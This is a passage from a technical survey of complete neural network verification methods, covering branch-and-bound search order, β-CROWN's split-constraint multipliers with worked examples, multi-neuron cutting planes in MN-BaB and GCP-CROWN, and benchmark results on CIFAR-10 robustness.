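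A poor split near the root adds work in every branch below it, so the α,β-CROWN version uses lookahead only in the first five rounds, on 15 candidates, and then returns to FSB. Across six image networks, this cut the time by 15% to 24% on average for properties that needed branch and bound for a proof, but it solved only two properties that FSB did not.

The gain was larger in Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex that runs on CPUs. On one set of 235 properties, lookahead raised the number solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. On easy problems, however, lookahead takes more time than it saves. One property took 0.2 seconds without it and 2.5 seconds with it, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

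Lookahead can also identify neurons that the verifier never needs to split, because a neuron that is active on both halves of a trial split is active on the whole sub-domain. *Lookahead Branching* uses this inference in Marabou but leaves it out of α,β-CROWN as unsound, because α-CROWN's bounds can get looser after a split. That reason does not seem to justify the exclusion. A bound that is valid on both halves is valid on the whole sub-domain, even if it is looser than the bound computed before the split.

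### Choosing the sub-domain and the depth

The order in which the verifier takes sub-domains off the list matters mainly when the property is false, since a proof has to deal with all of them. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, therefore sort sub-domains by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Their verifier, Oliva, gives an undecided sub-domain the score

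½ · (number of splits so far)/K + ½ · L/L_min,

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L is the sub-domain's negative lower bound and L_min is the lowest bound. Deep sub-domains score higher because little relaxation is left in them, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real violation. In a large network this term hardly counts. After 50 splits on Base it contributes less than 0.01, and the order is close to taking the lowest bound first, as Bunel and colleagues did in 2017. A second version sometimes follows the less promising half at random, and does so less and less as the search goes on.

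Zhang and colleagues report that Oliva is up to 80 times faster than their own LP-based baseline, which takes sub-domains in the order they were created. The median speed-up is about 2.2 times. They also compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 690 properties, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. On Base, Oliva's two versions solved 154 and 159 of 173 properties, while α,β-CROWN solved 58. On Deep, Oliva's versions solved 92 and 87 of 143, while α,β-CROWN solved 55. The paper lists 6,756 ReLUs for Deep, whereas Xu and colleagues list 3,756. Zhang and colleagues ran everything on an eight-core processor, however, so α,β-CROWN did not have the GPU it was designed for.

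*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared both verifiers on 500 properties of the same five networks, again on eight cores, and counted proofs and counterexamples separately. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 against 7), but α,β-CROWN proved more properties (364 against 284). This fits the argument that a good order helps to find violations but does little for proofs. It also shows how much the earlier result depended on the choice of properties.

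Ren and colleagues' own method, BMiner, saves bounding steps by going down several levels at once. The bound usually rises with each split along a path in the tree until it reaches zero, so the verifier can skip bounding every sub-domain on the way if it can estimate where that happens. One version doubles the number of additional splits (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) until the bound is non-negative, then finds the exact depth by binary search. A faster version extrapolates linearly. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1.5 after four splits, it rises by 0.125 per split, so the verifier next tries a depth of 16. After finding the depth, the verifier adds to the list the untested side of every split on the path.

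This method extends a single node deeply, which Algorithm 1 avoids, but it adds a check for overshooting. It relies on bounds that rise steadily. Bound propagation does not guarantee this, as the split on h₁ in the small network showed. Ren and colleagues found that bounds rarely fall in α,β-CROWN. On four of the five networks, at least 97% of paths had no drop in the bound. On the fifth, a digit network with four hidden layers, the share was 72%.

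The extrapolating version cut α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, and the doubling version cut it by about 4%. Overshooting made the extrapolating version up to 17% slower. The saving might be smaller on a GPU, because BMiner has to make the guesses along one path one after another, while the sub-domains it skips could have been processed in the same batch as others.

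### More than one GPU

GPU memory limits the batch size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin distributed the verifier over two A40 cards with 48 GB each. They divided the network's matrices between the cards, rather than the list of sub-domains, using two schemes from the training of large models.

Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix and the coefficients in the bound evenly between two cards. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory per card from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks it loosens the bounds, because the implementation falls back on interval arithmetic for some hidden layers to avoid communication between the cards. For a digit-classification network with six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds loosened by up to 792, which left them sound but useless for a proof.

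Under fully sharded data parallelism on two GPUs, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to those from one GPU. Peak memory fell by about a third for single bounding passes on wide networks.

In branch and bound, however, the second scheme saved no memory. With a batch of 4,096 sub-domains, each of the two cards used 1,541 MB, slightly more than the 1,537 MB one card used alone. The scheme divides only the weights, but the slopes α take up almost all of this memory because every sub-domain has its own set.

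In an early test, two cards appeared to have a 27-fold advantage over one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to the single-card program, which automatically enlarged its batches and so did a different amount of work. With equal batches, the advantage disappeared. They measured memory, not speed, and propose dividing the slopes between cards as the next step. Dividing the sub-domains would extend Algorithm 1 more directly, because the cards could bound them independently and exchange only the list. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say others have studied this and leave their own version to future work.

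## Putting split constraints into bound propagation, 2021

In March 2021, four months after *Fast and Complete*, Wang and colleagues published β-CROWN, a form of bound propagation that takes split constraints into account. It gives each split constraint a non-negative multiplier β, which the backward pass adds to or subtracts from one coefficient. Gradient steps adjust the multipliers and the slopes α together. With the best multipliers, the bound on a leaf equals the true minimum of f there, and the bound on an empty leaf normally grows until the verifier discards it. In principle, the search no longer needs a linear-programming (LP) solver.

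### One constraint and its multiplier

The example in the first section minimises 2x − y over the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The minimum is −3 over the whole square and −1 under the split constraint x − y ≥ 0. Bound propagation returns −3 even with the constraint, because the closed-form solution in its last step applies only to a complete box.

Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique in optimisation, moves the constraint into the objective. Choose some β ≥ 0 and minimise

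2x − y − β(x − y) = (2 − β)x + (β − 1)y

over the whole square. Wherever x − y ≥ 0, the new term is zero or negative, so the new expression is at most 2x − y. Its minimum over the square is therefore a sound lower bound on the constrained minimum. Each coordinate still acts alone, which gives

−|2 − β| − |β − 1|.

At β = 0, this is the old bound of −3. It rises to −2 at β = 0.5 and reaches its best value of −1, exactly the constrained minimum, at β = 1. It stays there until β = 2 and then falls.

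The same step works for any linear lower bound L(x) and any split constraint h ≥ 0. The constrained minimum can be written as

min over x of ( max over β ≥ 0 of [ L(x) − βh(x) ] ).

If x satisfies the constraint, the best choice is β = 0 and the inner maximum is L(x). If x violates it, −βh(x) is positive and grows without limit, so the outer minimum never settles on such an x. Taking the maximum first gives

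max over β ≥ 0 of ( min over x of [ L(x) − βh(x) ] ),

which can't be larger. This inequality is weak duality. The order matters in practice because the inner problem is now a minimum over the plain box, for which a formula exists. For a neuron on the inactive side, the constraint is h ≤ 0 and the term to add is +βh.

### The change to the backward pass

Back-substitution replaces each ReLU by a line and then substitutes for the neuron's input h. β-CROWN adds one operation between these steps. Once the bound on f is a weighted sum of the inputs h of some layer, the verifier

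- subtracts β from the coefficient of h for each neuron split to the active side,
- adds β to the coefficient of h for each neuron split to the inactive side,
- leaves all other coefficients as they are.

It then substitutes for h as before and continues to the next layer down, where it does the same with that layer's multipliers.

For a network with one hidden layer the result fits in one line. Let a·x + b be the bound that plain bound propagation gives in the sub-domain. For each split neuron j, let Wⱼ be its row of weights, and let sⱼ be −1 if the neuron is on the active side and +1 if it is on the inactive side. On a box of radius ε around x₀, the bound is

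a·x₀ + b + Σⱼ sⱼβⱼhⱼ(x₀) − ε·Σᵢ |aᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼβⱼWⱼᵢ|.

The first sum is the value of the multiplier terms at the centre of the box. The multipliers also shift the coefficient of each input inside the absolute values, and a good choice of multipliers makes these coefficients small. If every β is zero, both sums over j vanish and the CROWN formula remains.

Theorem 3.1 in Wang and colleagues' paper gives the version for any number of layers:

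max over β ≥ 0 of ( min over x in the box of [ (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ] ),

where P and q collect the coefficients that the multipliers bring in. In a deep network, a, P, q and c themselves depend on the slopes and multipliers. A multiplier can change the sign of a coefficient, and the sign determines whether the upper or the lower line replaces a ReLU in the layer below.

The bound is sound even with poor multipliers. At every input in the sub-domain, each added term is zero or negative, whatever the β, so the expression stays at or below f. The verifier can stop after any number of steps and use the best bound so far, as it can when optimizing the slopes.

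For a constraint h ≥ 0, the derivative of the bound with respect to β is −h, evaluated at the point that minimizes the current expression. A gradient step therefore raises β if that point violates the constraint (h < 0), which increases the penalty for the violation, and lowers β if h is positive there. The verifier resets any negative β to zero but sets no upper limit. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues optimized α and β together for 20 steps, with starting learning rates of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β.

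Split constraints add little computation. A sub-domain with 20 splits needs 20 multipliers, but the products with the weight matrices stay the same, so the bounds can still be computed in large batches on a GPU. Splits of the input box need no multipliers, because half of a box is also a box and the formula Li and colleagues use to minimise over a box accepts any lower and upper limits. Their control pipeline splits inputs, so it can account for every split exactly without β.

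### Recovering what a split used to lose

Splitting a ReLU removes its adjustable slope, which made the bound worse in the small network. β gives the verifier another parameter to adjust instead.

Suppose that a ReLU has a positive weight w in the bound on f. Before the split, its lower line contributes αw to the coefficient of h, which can be anything from 0 to w. After the split, the contribution is

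- w − β on the active side, which can be any number up to w,
- β on the inactive side, which can be any number from 0 upward.

Both ranges contain the old range, so on each side of the split some value of β gives the same bound as before the split, and a different value may give a better one.

The small network has x between −1 and 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = x − 0.5 and f = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂). Its bound before any split is −0.25, at α = 0.25. After a split on h₁, plain bound propagation gives −1 on the active side and −0.5 on the inactive side. With a multiplier, the lower bounds on f are

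- active: (0.75 − β)·x − 0.25,
- inactive: (β − 0.25)·x − 0.25.

Setting β to 0.75 on the active side and 0.25 on the inactive side removes x, and both bounds return to −0.25. The LP gives the same value on both sides when the verifier leaves the bounds on h₂ unchanged.

This agreement holds in general, by Corollary 3.2.1 in Wang and colleagues' paper. If α and β are optimal and the hidden-layer bounds are fixed, β-CROWN's bound equals the minimum of the LP that includes the split constraints. The duality argument for slopes also applies here, with the βs as the LP's multipliers for the split constraints. A split can therefore never lower the best bound, whatever the sign of the neuron's weight, since the LP on either side has a smaller feasible region than before.

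*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) derives the same formula from the LP. It starts with Salman and colleagues' dual of the relaxed problem, which has multipliers for both the linear layers and the ReLUs. The hidden neurons' variables are unbounded in this form, so the minimum is minus infinity unless their coefficients are zero. Setting those coefficients to zero makes each layer's multipliers equal to the transposed weight matrix times the next layer's multipliers, which is the backward pass of bound propagation.

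For convenience, this derivation puts a sign constraint on every stable neuron, including those that were stable before any split, but only the split neurons need a β. If the hidden-layer bounds already imply that h ≥ 0, the constraint follows from the rest of the LP, and a multiplier on it can't raise the best bound.

### The undecided leaves

When the search splits h₁ and then h₂, plain bound propagation fails to decide two of the small network's four leaves. One contains inputs and the other is empty.

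On the leaf with h₁ active and h₂ inactive, f equals x, and the constraints are x ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≤ 0. Adding both terms gives

x − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5) = (1 − β₁ + β₂)·x − 0.5β₂,

and the minimum over the box is −|1 − β₁ + β₂| − 0.5β₂. At β = (0, 0) it is −1, the bound that left the leaf undecided. At β = (1, 0) the coefficient of x vanishes and the bound is 0, which is the true minimum on the leaf and proves the property there. The second multiplier stays at zero because the constraint x ≤ 0.5 doesn't affect the minimum of x.

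On the leaf with h₁ inactive and h₂ active, f is 0.5 − x and the constraints are x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. No input satisfies both. The expression is now

0.5 − x + β₁x − β₂(x − 0.5) = (β₁ − β₂ − 1)·x + 0.5 + 0.5β₂.

Choosing β₁ = 1 + β₂ removes x and leaves a bound of 0.5 + 0.5β₂. Since β₂ can be as large as we like, the bound has no upper limit.

A contradiction between constraints shows up in this way because the constraints can be added together. Here, x ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0 sum to 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false. Raising both multipliers by t adds t times the left-hand side of that sum, or 0.5t, to the bound at every point of the box. Whenever linear constraints conflict on a box, some non-negative combination of them likewise adds a positive amount to the bound at every point.

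| Sign of h₁ | Sign of h₂ | Bound with β = 0 | Best bound | Multipliers (β₁, β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-negative | non-negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| non-negative | negative | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| negative | non-negative | −0.5 | no limit | (1 + t, t), t growing |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The verifier discards every sub-domain whose bound reaches zero, so it doesn't have to recognise a contradiction. On the empty leaf, the starting expression is smallest at x = 1, where h₁ = 1 violates x ≤ 0. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises β₁ to 0.5 and leaves β₂ at zero, because the second constraint holds at x = 1. After this one step, the bound is already 0. If the aim is to compute the minimum of f rather than to prove f ≥ 0, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the lower bound with an upper bound. The small network's output never exceeds 0.5, so a lower bound above 0.5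 means that the leaf is empty.

The result is slightly different for the always-zero network that Xu and colleagues used to prove that bound propagation alone is incomplete. On one of its empty leaves, f is −x and the constraints are x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. The bound is −|β₁ − β₂ − 1|, which has a maximum of 0, reached at β = (1, 0). It can't exceed 0 because both constraints hold at x = 0 once the strict inequality is relaxed to ≤. A bound of 0 still proves the property. The same happens on the other empty leaf, with the roles of the multipliers reversed.

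### Completeness without a linear program

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete (Theorem 3.3). They again consider a search that has split every unstable neuron.

1. As before, the minimum of f over the box is the smallest of the minima over the leaves.
2. On a leaf, every ReLU is linear, so the bound uses no slopes and no hidden-layer bounds. The multipliers β are the only variables left.
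3. The bound is a concave function of β. For each fixed x, the expression is linear in β, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.
4. By Corollary 3.2.1, the maximum over β equals the LP's minimum. The LP is exact on a leaf, so this is the true minimum of f there.

The third step fails at nodes above the leaves of the search tree if the verifier also optimises slopes or hidden-layer bounds, because the joint problem need not be concave. The theorem still holds, since the search can always split further.

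To make convergence independent of a preset learning rate, Wang and colleagues suggest a line search, which tries different step lengths along the gradient and takes the best. This doesn't quite work as a guarantee, because the bound has kinks where a coefficient of x changes sign. The empty leaf of the small network provides an example. Its bound is

0.5 + 0.5β₂ − |β₁ − β₂ − 1|.

From (0, 0), the best step along the gradient leads to (1, 0), where the bound is 0.5. The coefficient of x is now zero, so every x in the box is a minimiser, and the computed gradient depends on which one the program picks. With x = 1 it points towards a larger β₁, with x = 0 towards a larger β₂, and with x = −1 towards a smaller β₁ and a larger β₂. The bound starts to fall immediately in each of these directions, so the line search returns a zero-length step and the bound stays at 0.5. It would rise without limit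 if both multipliers increased together.

Stalling is harmless here because a bound of 0.5 is enough for the proof, but on another leaf the bound could stall below zero. The standard remedy is to replace the line search with step sizes that shrink to zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite. Such steps can temporarily lower the bound, but the best bound found still converges to the maximum. The third step of the proof holds under a rule of this kind.

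Even then, the bound is guaranteed to reach the true minimum on a leaf only in the limit. If that minimum is above zero, the bound passes zero after finitely many steps. If it is exactly zero, the bound may approach zero from below without reaching it. On the leaf where f equals x, steps of 0.3 move β₁ to 0.9 and then 1.2, which give bounds of −0.1 and −0.2, and only β₁ = 1 gives 0. When the property is false, the bound on some leaf converges to a negative number, but this alone doesn't provide a counterexample. An LP solver returns an input along with the minimum, whereas a verifier that uses only β has to test inputs to find a counterexample.

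### Conflicts that gradient steps miss

A practical verifier takes a small, fixed number of steps, so it can miss a conflict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The bound then stays negative on a sub-domain that contains no inputs, and the verifier wastes time splitting it.

Multiplying the small network's output by 10 shows how easily this can happen. The property f ≥ 0 means the same as before. On the empty leaf, however, f is now 5 − 10x, and with β₂ = 0 the bound is

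5 − |β₁ − 10|.

The bound starts at −5 and reaches zero only when β₁ is 5. Wang and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which adapts its steps to the size of the gradient. The gradient with respect to β₁ is constant here, so each step moves β₁ by the learning rate, which starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2% per step. After 20 steps, β₁ is about 0.83 and the bound is about −4.2. The verifier would therefore leave the leaf undecided, even though the leaf is empty and the best possible bound has no limit. If the learning rate stayed at 0.05, 100 steps would be enough for the proof, and about 200 would bring the bound to 5.

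At a leaf, the verifier can't make up for this by splitting again, so it has to run more steps or call an LP solver, as Xu and colleagues' algorithm does. Above the leaves, some ReLUs are still relaxed, so the LP can miss conflicts, and β-CROWN misses those too for any choice of multipliers.

Most of Wang and colleagues' runs ended before splitting every unstable neuron, so the program seldom reaches the part of the search tree where the completeness theorem applies. In practice, β matters mainly because it tightens the bounds higher in the tree, where a better bound removes a whole subtree.

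### Hidden-layer bounds from the root

The split constraints could also tighten the hidden-layer bounds, because each of these bounds is a minimum or maximum over the same sub-domain and can have its own multipliers. Wang and colleagues say that β-CROWN generally gives better bounds than typical LP verifiers when it optimises the hidden-layer bounds jointly in this way.

In the small network, the gain is large. Suppose that the verifier has split h₁ and now recomputes the bounds on h₂.

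- *Inactive side, x ≤ 0.* The upper bound on h₂ = x − 0.5 becomes |1 − β| − 0.5, which is −0.5 at β = 1. The neuron is now inactive, f is 0, and the property holds.
- *Active side, x ≥ 0.* The lower bound on h₂ rises from −1.5 to −0.5, and the upper line for ReLU(h₂) becomes 0.5x. The bound on f is then the minimum of (0.5 − β)·x, which is 0 at β = 0.5.

A single split proves the property, even though it is on the neuron that caused the earlier difficulty. If the verifier instead keeps the bounds on h₂ from the whole box, the bound on both sides of the split stays at −0.25, and the verifier has to split h₂ as well.

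Recomputing every lower and upper bound takes a lot of work in a larger network. The Base network for CIFAR-10 has 3,172 ReLUs, so there are up to 6,344 additional optimisation problems in each sub-domain, compared with one for the bound on f. With 20 splits, there could be over 120,000 multipliers instead of 20, and the number of slopes grows in the same way.

The complete verifier keeps most hidden-layer bounds from the root, which remain sound because every sub-domain lies inside the original box. In a sub-domain, β-CROWN can therefore match the value of the LP that uses these inherited bounds, not that of the tightest LP available there.

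Recomputing the bounds might be better in a small network with few neurons to bound, or when each split affects many later neurons.

### Results on the CIFAR-10 networks

Wang and colleagues tested the complete verifier on 100 properties for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives average times and, in brackets, the share of properties that timed out. The decomposition method is the 2021 follow-up to Bunel and colleagues' work on Lagrangian decomposition.

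| Verifier | Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast and Complete* | BaBSR | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition | FSB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

On Base, the drop from 695 to 118 seconds overstates the effect of the multipliers, because it also includes the change of splitting rule from BaBSR to filtered smart branching (FSB). With BaBSR in both verifiers, the average time falls from 695 to 226 seconds, a factor of about three. Switching to FSB accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Wang and colleagues took the baseline times from those methods' own authors, so differences in hardware and software may also contribute.

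Timeouts make up most of these averages. If each one counts as 3,600 seconds, the 17% of properties that *Fast and Complete* left unsolved on Base contribute 612 of its 695 seconds, and the properties it solved took about 100 seconds on average. The same calculation gives about 11 seconds for β-CROWN with either splitting rule, although the sets of solved properties differ and β-CROWN's include harder ones. FSB's main benefit on Base was therefore that it solved three more properties within the hour.

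β-CROWN and Lagrangian decomposition can both approach the same LP bound, both keep the split constraints, and here both use FSB, but β-CROWN was two to three times as fast on Base and Wide. Because they can approach the same bound, the remaining explanations are the speed of each step, the quality of the hidden-layer bounds, and how close each method comes to the optimum in the steps it takes.

β-CROWN with BaBSR visited many more branches on Base than *Fast and Complete*, about 510,000 on average against 120,000. This doesn't mean its bounds were looser. A run that times out keeps visiting branches until the hour is over, so a faster verifier accumulates more of them. On Deep, where there were hardly any timeouts, the order reverses, with about 205 branches for β-CROWN and 2,455 for *Fast and Complete*.

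Wang and colleagues also used β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier by stopping the search early. They compared this with semidefinite programming, a slow relaxation that usually gives the tightest bounds of any incomplete method. β-CROWN proved robustness for more images in about a thousandth of the time.

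## Tighter relaxations that link several neurons, from 2022

When the hidden-layer bounds are fixed, β-CROWN's bound cannot exceed the minimum of the triangle LP. This LP is loose because it relaxes each ReLU separately. Starting in 2022, researchers tightened it with constraints that involve several neurons at once, and added these constraints to bound propagation in much the same way as split constraints.

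### The limit of relaxing each neuron separately

The triangle is the tightest linear relaxation for a single neuron. It is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, so every point in it is an average of points on the graph. Any linear constraint on h and g that cut into the triangle would therefore also exclude some pair that the ReLU produces.

The looseness arises because different neurons can average over different inputs. In the small network, x runs from −1 to 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = x − 0.5 and f = g₁ − g₂, where g₁ = ReLU(h₁) and g₂ = ReLU(h₂). The triangle LP reaches its minimum of −0.25 at x = 0, with g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 0.25. This g₂ is the average of the second neuron's outputs at x = −1 and x = 1, while g₁ is the first neuron's output at x = 0. If both neurons averaged over −1 and 1, g₁ would be 0.5 and f would be 0.25. Each triangle constrains only its own neuron, so the LP allows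 g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 0.25 together even though no single average over inputs produces both.

Salman and colleagues, who named this limit the convex relaxation barrier, also showed that skipping the relaxation and attaching multipliers directly to the exact equations g = max(0, h) doesn't avoid it. The best bound is again the triangle LP's. On their networks, the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one the relaxed methods could prove safe. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, which may not have found the smallest perturbation that works.

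### One inequality for the small network

In the small network, h₂ is always 0.5 below h₁, and a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so g₂ ≤ g₁. In integer programming, a constraint like this is called a cutting plane, or cut. It removes part of the relaxation but no point that the network can reach. With this cut in the LP, the root lower bound on f = g₁ − g₂ rises from −0.25 to 0, which proves the property without a split.

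Bound propagation can use the cut through a multiplier γ ≥ 0. The term γ(g₂ − g₁) is zero or negative at every input, so

f + γ(g₂ − g₁) = (1 − γ)·(g₁ − g₂)

never exceeds f. Up to γ = 1, the multiplier just scales the old bound of −0.25 by 1 − γ. Beyond 1, both weights change sign, so the upper line now replaces g₁ and the lower line replaces g₂. The best bound is then −0.75(γ − 1).

| γ | Best bound on f |
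|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.375 |

The cut shortens the quickest proof from three bounds to one, but it must be found first. In principle, enough cuts would describe the convex hull of all the neurons' joint values, and the LP's minimum would then be the true minimum. Given the hardness results in the first section, no fast method is likely to find those cuts for every network.

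### MN-BaB: constraints within a layer

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* takes its constraints from PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that computes joint constraints for groups of neurons in the same layer. Its own verifier, MN-BaB, adds them to branch and bound. The constraints for one layer have the form

P·g + R·h ≤ p,

where g holds the layer's outputs and h its inputs. In the small network, the cut has P = (−1, 1), R = 0 and p = 0. Each constraint gets a multiplier γ ≥ 0, and the backward pass handles a ReLU layer in three steps:

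1. Add γ·P to the weights on the outputs g, and subtract γ·p from the constant.
2. Replace each output by its upper or lower line, according to the sign of its new weight.
3. Add γ·R to the coefficients of the inputs h, together with the terms for the split constraints, β or −β.

The weights have to change before the verifier chooses the lines, because a multiplier can reverse a weight's sign, as it does in the example when γ > 1.

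MN-BaB optimises α, β and γ together by projected gradient ascent, and updates γ the same way as β. In the small network at γ = 0, the current minimum violates the cut by g₂ − g₁ = 0.25, so the first step raises γ. The search remains complete because, at a leaf, the verifier can set all the γs to zero, and the best β then gives the exact minimum as before.

The multipliers also guide splitting. A large γ marks a constraint that strongly affects the bound, so MN-BaB's splitting rule, called ACS, scores each neuron by

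|γ·P| + |γ·R|,

taking the entries that belong to that neuron. This needs no additional backward pass. A second change divides the score by the estimated number of operations that the next bounding step would take. Splits in later layers need less work, because MN-BaB keeps the hidden-layer bounds up to and including the layer of the split neuron.

The clearest test used ResNet6-A, a residual network for CIFAR-10 that classifies 84% of images correctly. The table shows how many of 100 images MN-BaB proved robust at ε = 1/255, with average times. An attack put the upper bound on this number at 75.

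| Splitting | Without multi-neuron constraints | With them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (0.4 s) | 39 (13.2 s) |
| BaBSR | 42 (247 s) | 47 (213 s) |
| BaBSR, adjusted for cost | 46 (219 s) | 48 (203 s) |
| ACS, adjusted for cost | – | 55 (171 s) |

The constraints make each bound much tighter but 33 times as slow to compute. During the search, they cut the number of sub-domains needed to reach the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the average time with BaBSR fell by only 14%. This average understates the gain because timeouts count equally in both versions. The full method verified 13 more images than BaBSR alone, 5 because of the constraints and 8 because of the new splitting rule and cost adjustment.

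MN-BaB proved 55 images on ResNet6-A, and β-CROWN proved 52. On a more strongly regularised network with the same architecture, both proved 67, but MN-BaB took 38 seconds on average and β-CROWN took 106. On a larger network, ResNet8-A, MN-BaB proved 23 out of 100 images and β-CROWN proved 18, which is the paper's headline relative gain of 28%. On two small, older benchmark networks, MN-BaB proved slightly fewer images than β-CROWN.

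### GCP-CROWN: cuts with on/off variables

PRIMA's constraints cover only the inputs and outputs of one layer. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation to cuts that can combine neurons from any layers and include each ReLU's on/off choice.

The on/off choice comes from the integer-programming form of the problem. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable z, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Besides g ≥ 0 and g ≥ h, the program requires

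- g ≤ u·z,
- g ≤ h − l(1 − z).

With z = 1, these constraints force g = h, and with z = 0 they force g = 0. If z can take any value between 0 and 1, g is largest where its two upper limits meet, at z = (h − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives the upper side of the triangle. The usual LP therefore leaves z out, but then it cannot express cuts that involve z.

For instance, if h₂ is active in the small network, x and g₁ are both at least 0.5. That gives the cut 0.5·z₂ ≤ g₁. This cut and g₂ ≤ 0.5·z₂ together imply g₂ ≤ g₁, which again proves the property at the root.

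As in MN-BaB, each cut gets a non-negative multiplier, which changes the coefficients of g and h as the backward pass reaches them. The new part is the coefficient of z. Suppose that the bound contains −w·g for an unstable neuron, with w > 0, and that the cuts contribute +q·z. Multiply g ≤ u·z by w − π and g ≤ h − l(1 − z) by π, then add them. The choice

π = (w·u − q)/(u − l)

makes z cancel, which leaves

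−w·g + q·z ≥ −π·(h − l).

If the formula gives a π below 0 or above w, the verifier uses the nearest allowed value and adjusts the constant to match. With q = 0, the result is the triangle's upper line, and a positive q flattens that line. For the cut above, h₂ has w = 1 and q = 0.5γ, so π = 0.25(1 − γ). At γ = 1, the line is flat at zero and the cut reduces the weight on g₁ from 1 to 1 − γ = 0, so the bound on f is 0. Theorem 3.1 in the paper has a plus sign in front of q, but the lemma used to prove it gives a minus sign, and z cancels only with the minus sign.

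Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the best slopes and multipliers may not reach the minimum of the LP with cuts. This is because this rule sets some of the LP's multipliers by formula. For example, the formula for a neuron with positive weight leaves out the constraint g ≤ u·z, so z can be 0 in the bound even where the neuron's output is positive. The bound is still sound, but β-CROWN's exact match with its LP is lost. With no cuts, the method reduces to β-CROWN, so the search is still complete.

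### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial solver for integer programs. Such solvers generate cuts routinely, and Zhang and colleagues had noticed that a solver of this kind could prove some difficult properties with almost no branching. They switched off branching in CPLEX so that it produced only cuts. One copy of the solver runs on the CPU for each wrong class, while the GPU runs branch and bound. In every round, the verifier collects any new cuts and uses them in its later bounds, without ever waiting for the solver. Every cut holds over the whole box, so it also holds in every sub-domain.

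Since the cuts improve over time, the verifier reverses the usual search order and takes the sub-domains with the highest lower bounds first. These need the least tightening, and the verifier leaves the harder ones until the cuts are stronger. It optimises the multipliers with 20 steps of Adam.

For 39 difficult properties of the CIFAR-10 networks, CPLEX generated 65,647 cuts, or 1,683 per property on average. Each contained at least one on/off variable, and over 99% combined neurons from several layers. PRIMA's constraints could not have expressed any of these cuts. Without splitting, the cuts raised the average root bound from −2.54 to about −2.03 and proved only 4 of the 39 properties. They mainly shortened the search that followed.

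The next table shows average times on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with timeouts after one hour in brackets. The middle column is an ordinary integer-programming solver that uses hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN.

| Network | β-CROWN | Integer programming | GCP-CROWN | Branches, β-CROWN | Branches, GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s (3%) | 336 s (3%) | 4.1 s (0%) | 208,018 | 2,581 |
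| Wide | 78 s (2%) | 204 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 116,913 | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s (0%) | 77 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) | 41 | 111 |

The drop from 118 to 4.1 seconds on Base comes mostly from the three properties on which β-CROWN timed out. The cuts matter most for the few properties that would otherwise run for an hour or more. On Deep, where β-CROWN needed only 41 branches, the cuts did not shorten the search.

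The difference is larger on a harder set of 30 properties from the 2021 verification competition. An attack disproves three of them. Of the other 27, β-CROWN's verifier proved 11, MN-BaB 10 and GCP-CROWN 23. The paper's text gives 22 for GCP-CROWN, but its table lists 23 and a matching timeout rate.

### Fewer sub-domains, but slower ones

A tighter bound that takes c times as long to compute has to save about log₂ c splits on every branch to make up for the extra time. For MN-BaB's 33-fold slowdown at the root, that is about five splits.

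GCP-CROWN needs to save fewer splits per branch to make up for its slower processing. Dividing the branches in the table by the times gives about 1,760 branches per second for β-CROWN on Base and 630 for GCP-CROWN. Saving two splits per branch would more than offset this 2.8-fold slowdown, and the number of branches fell by a factor of 80. This estimate is rough, since the two sets of runs may have used different hardware and start-up takes up more of a short run.

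Seven other networks, with 200 images each, show both sides of the trade. GCP-CROWN proved robustness for 1.5 to 6 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on every one, but its average time was higher on five of them. MN-BaB ran on four and did no better than β-CROWN on any:

| CIFAR-10 network | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN | Not disproved by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 44.0% (5.8 s) | 42.5% (68 s) | 48.5% (9.8 s) | 50.0% |
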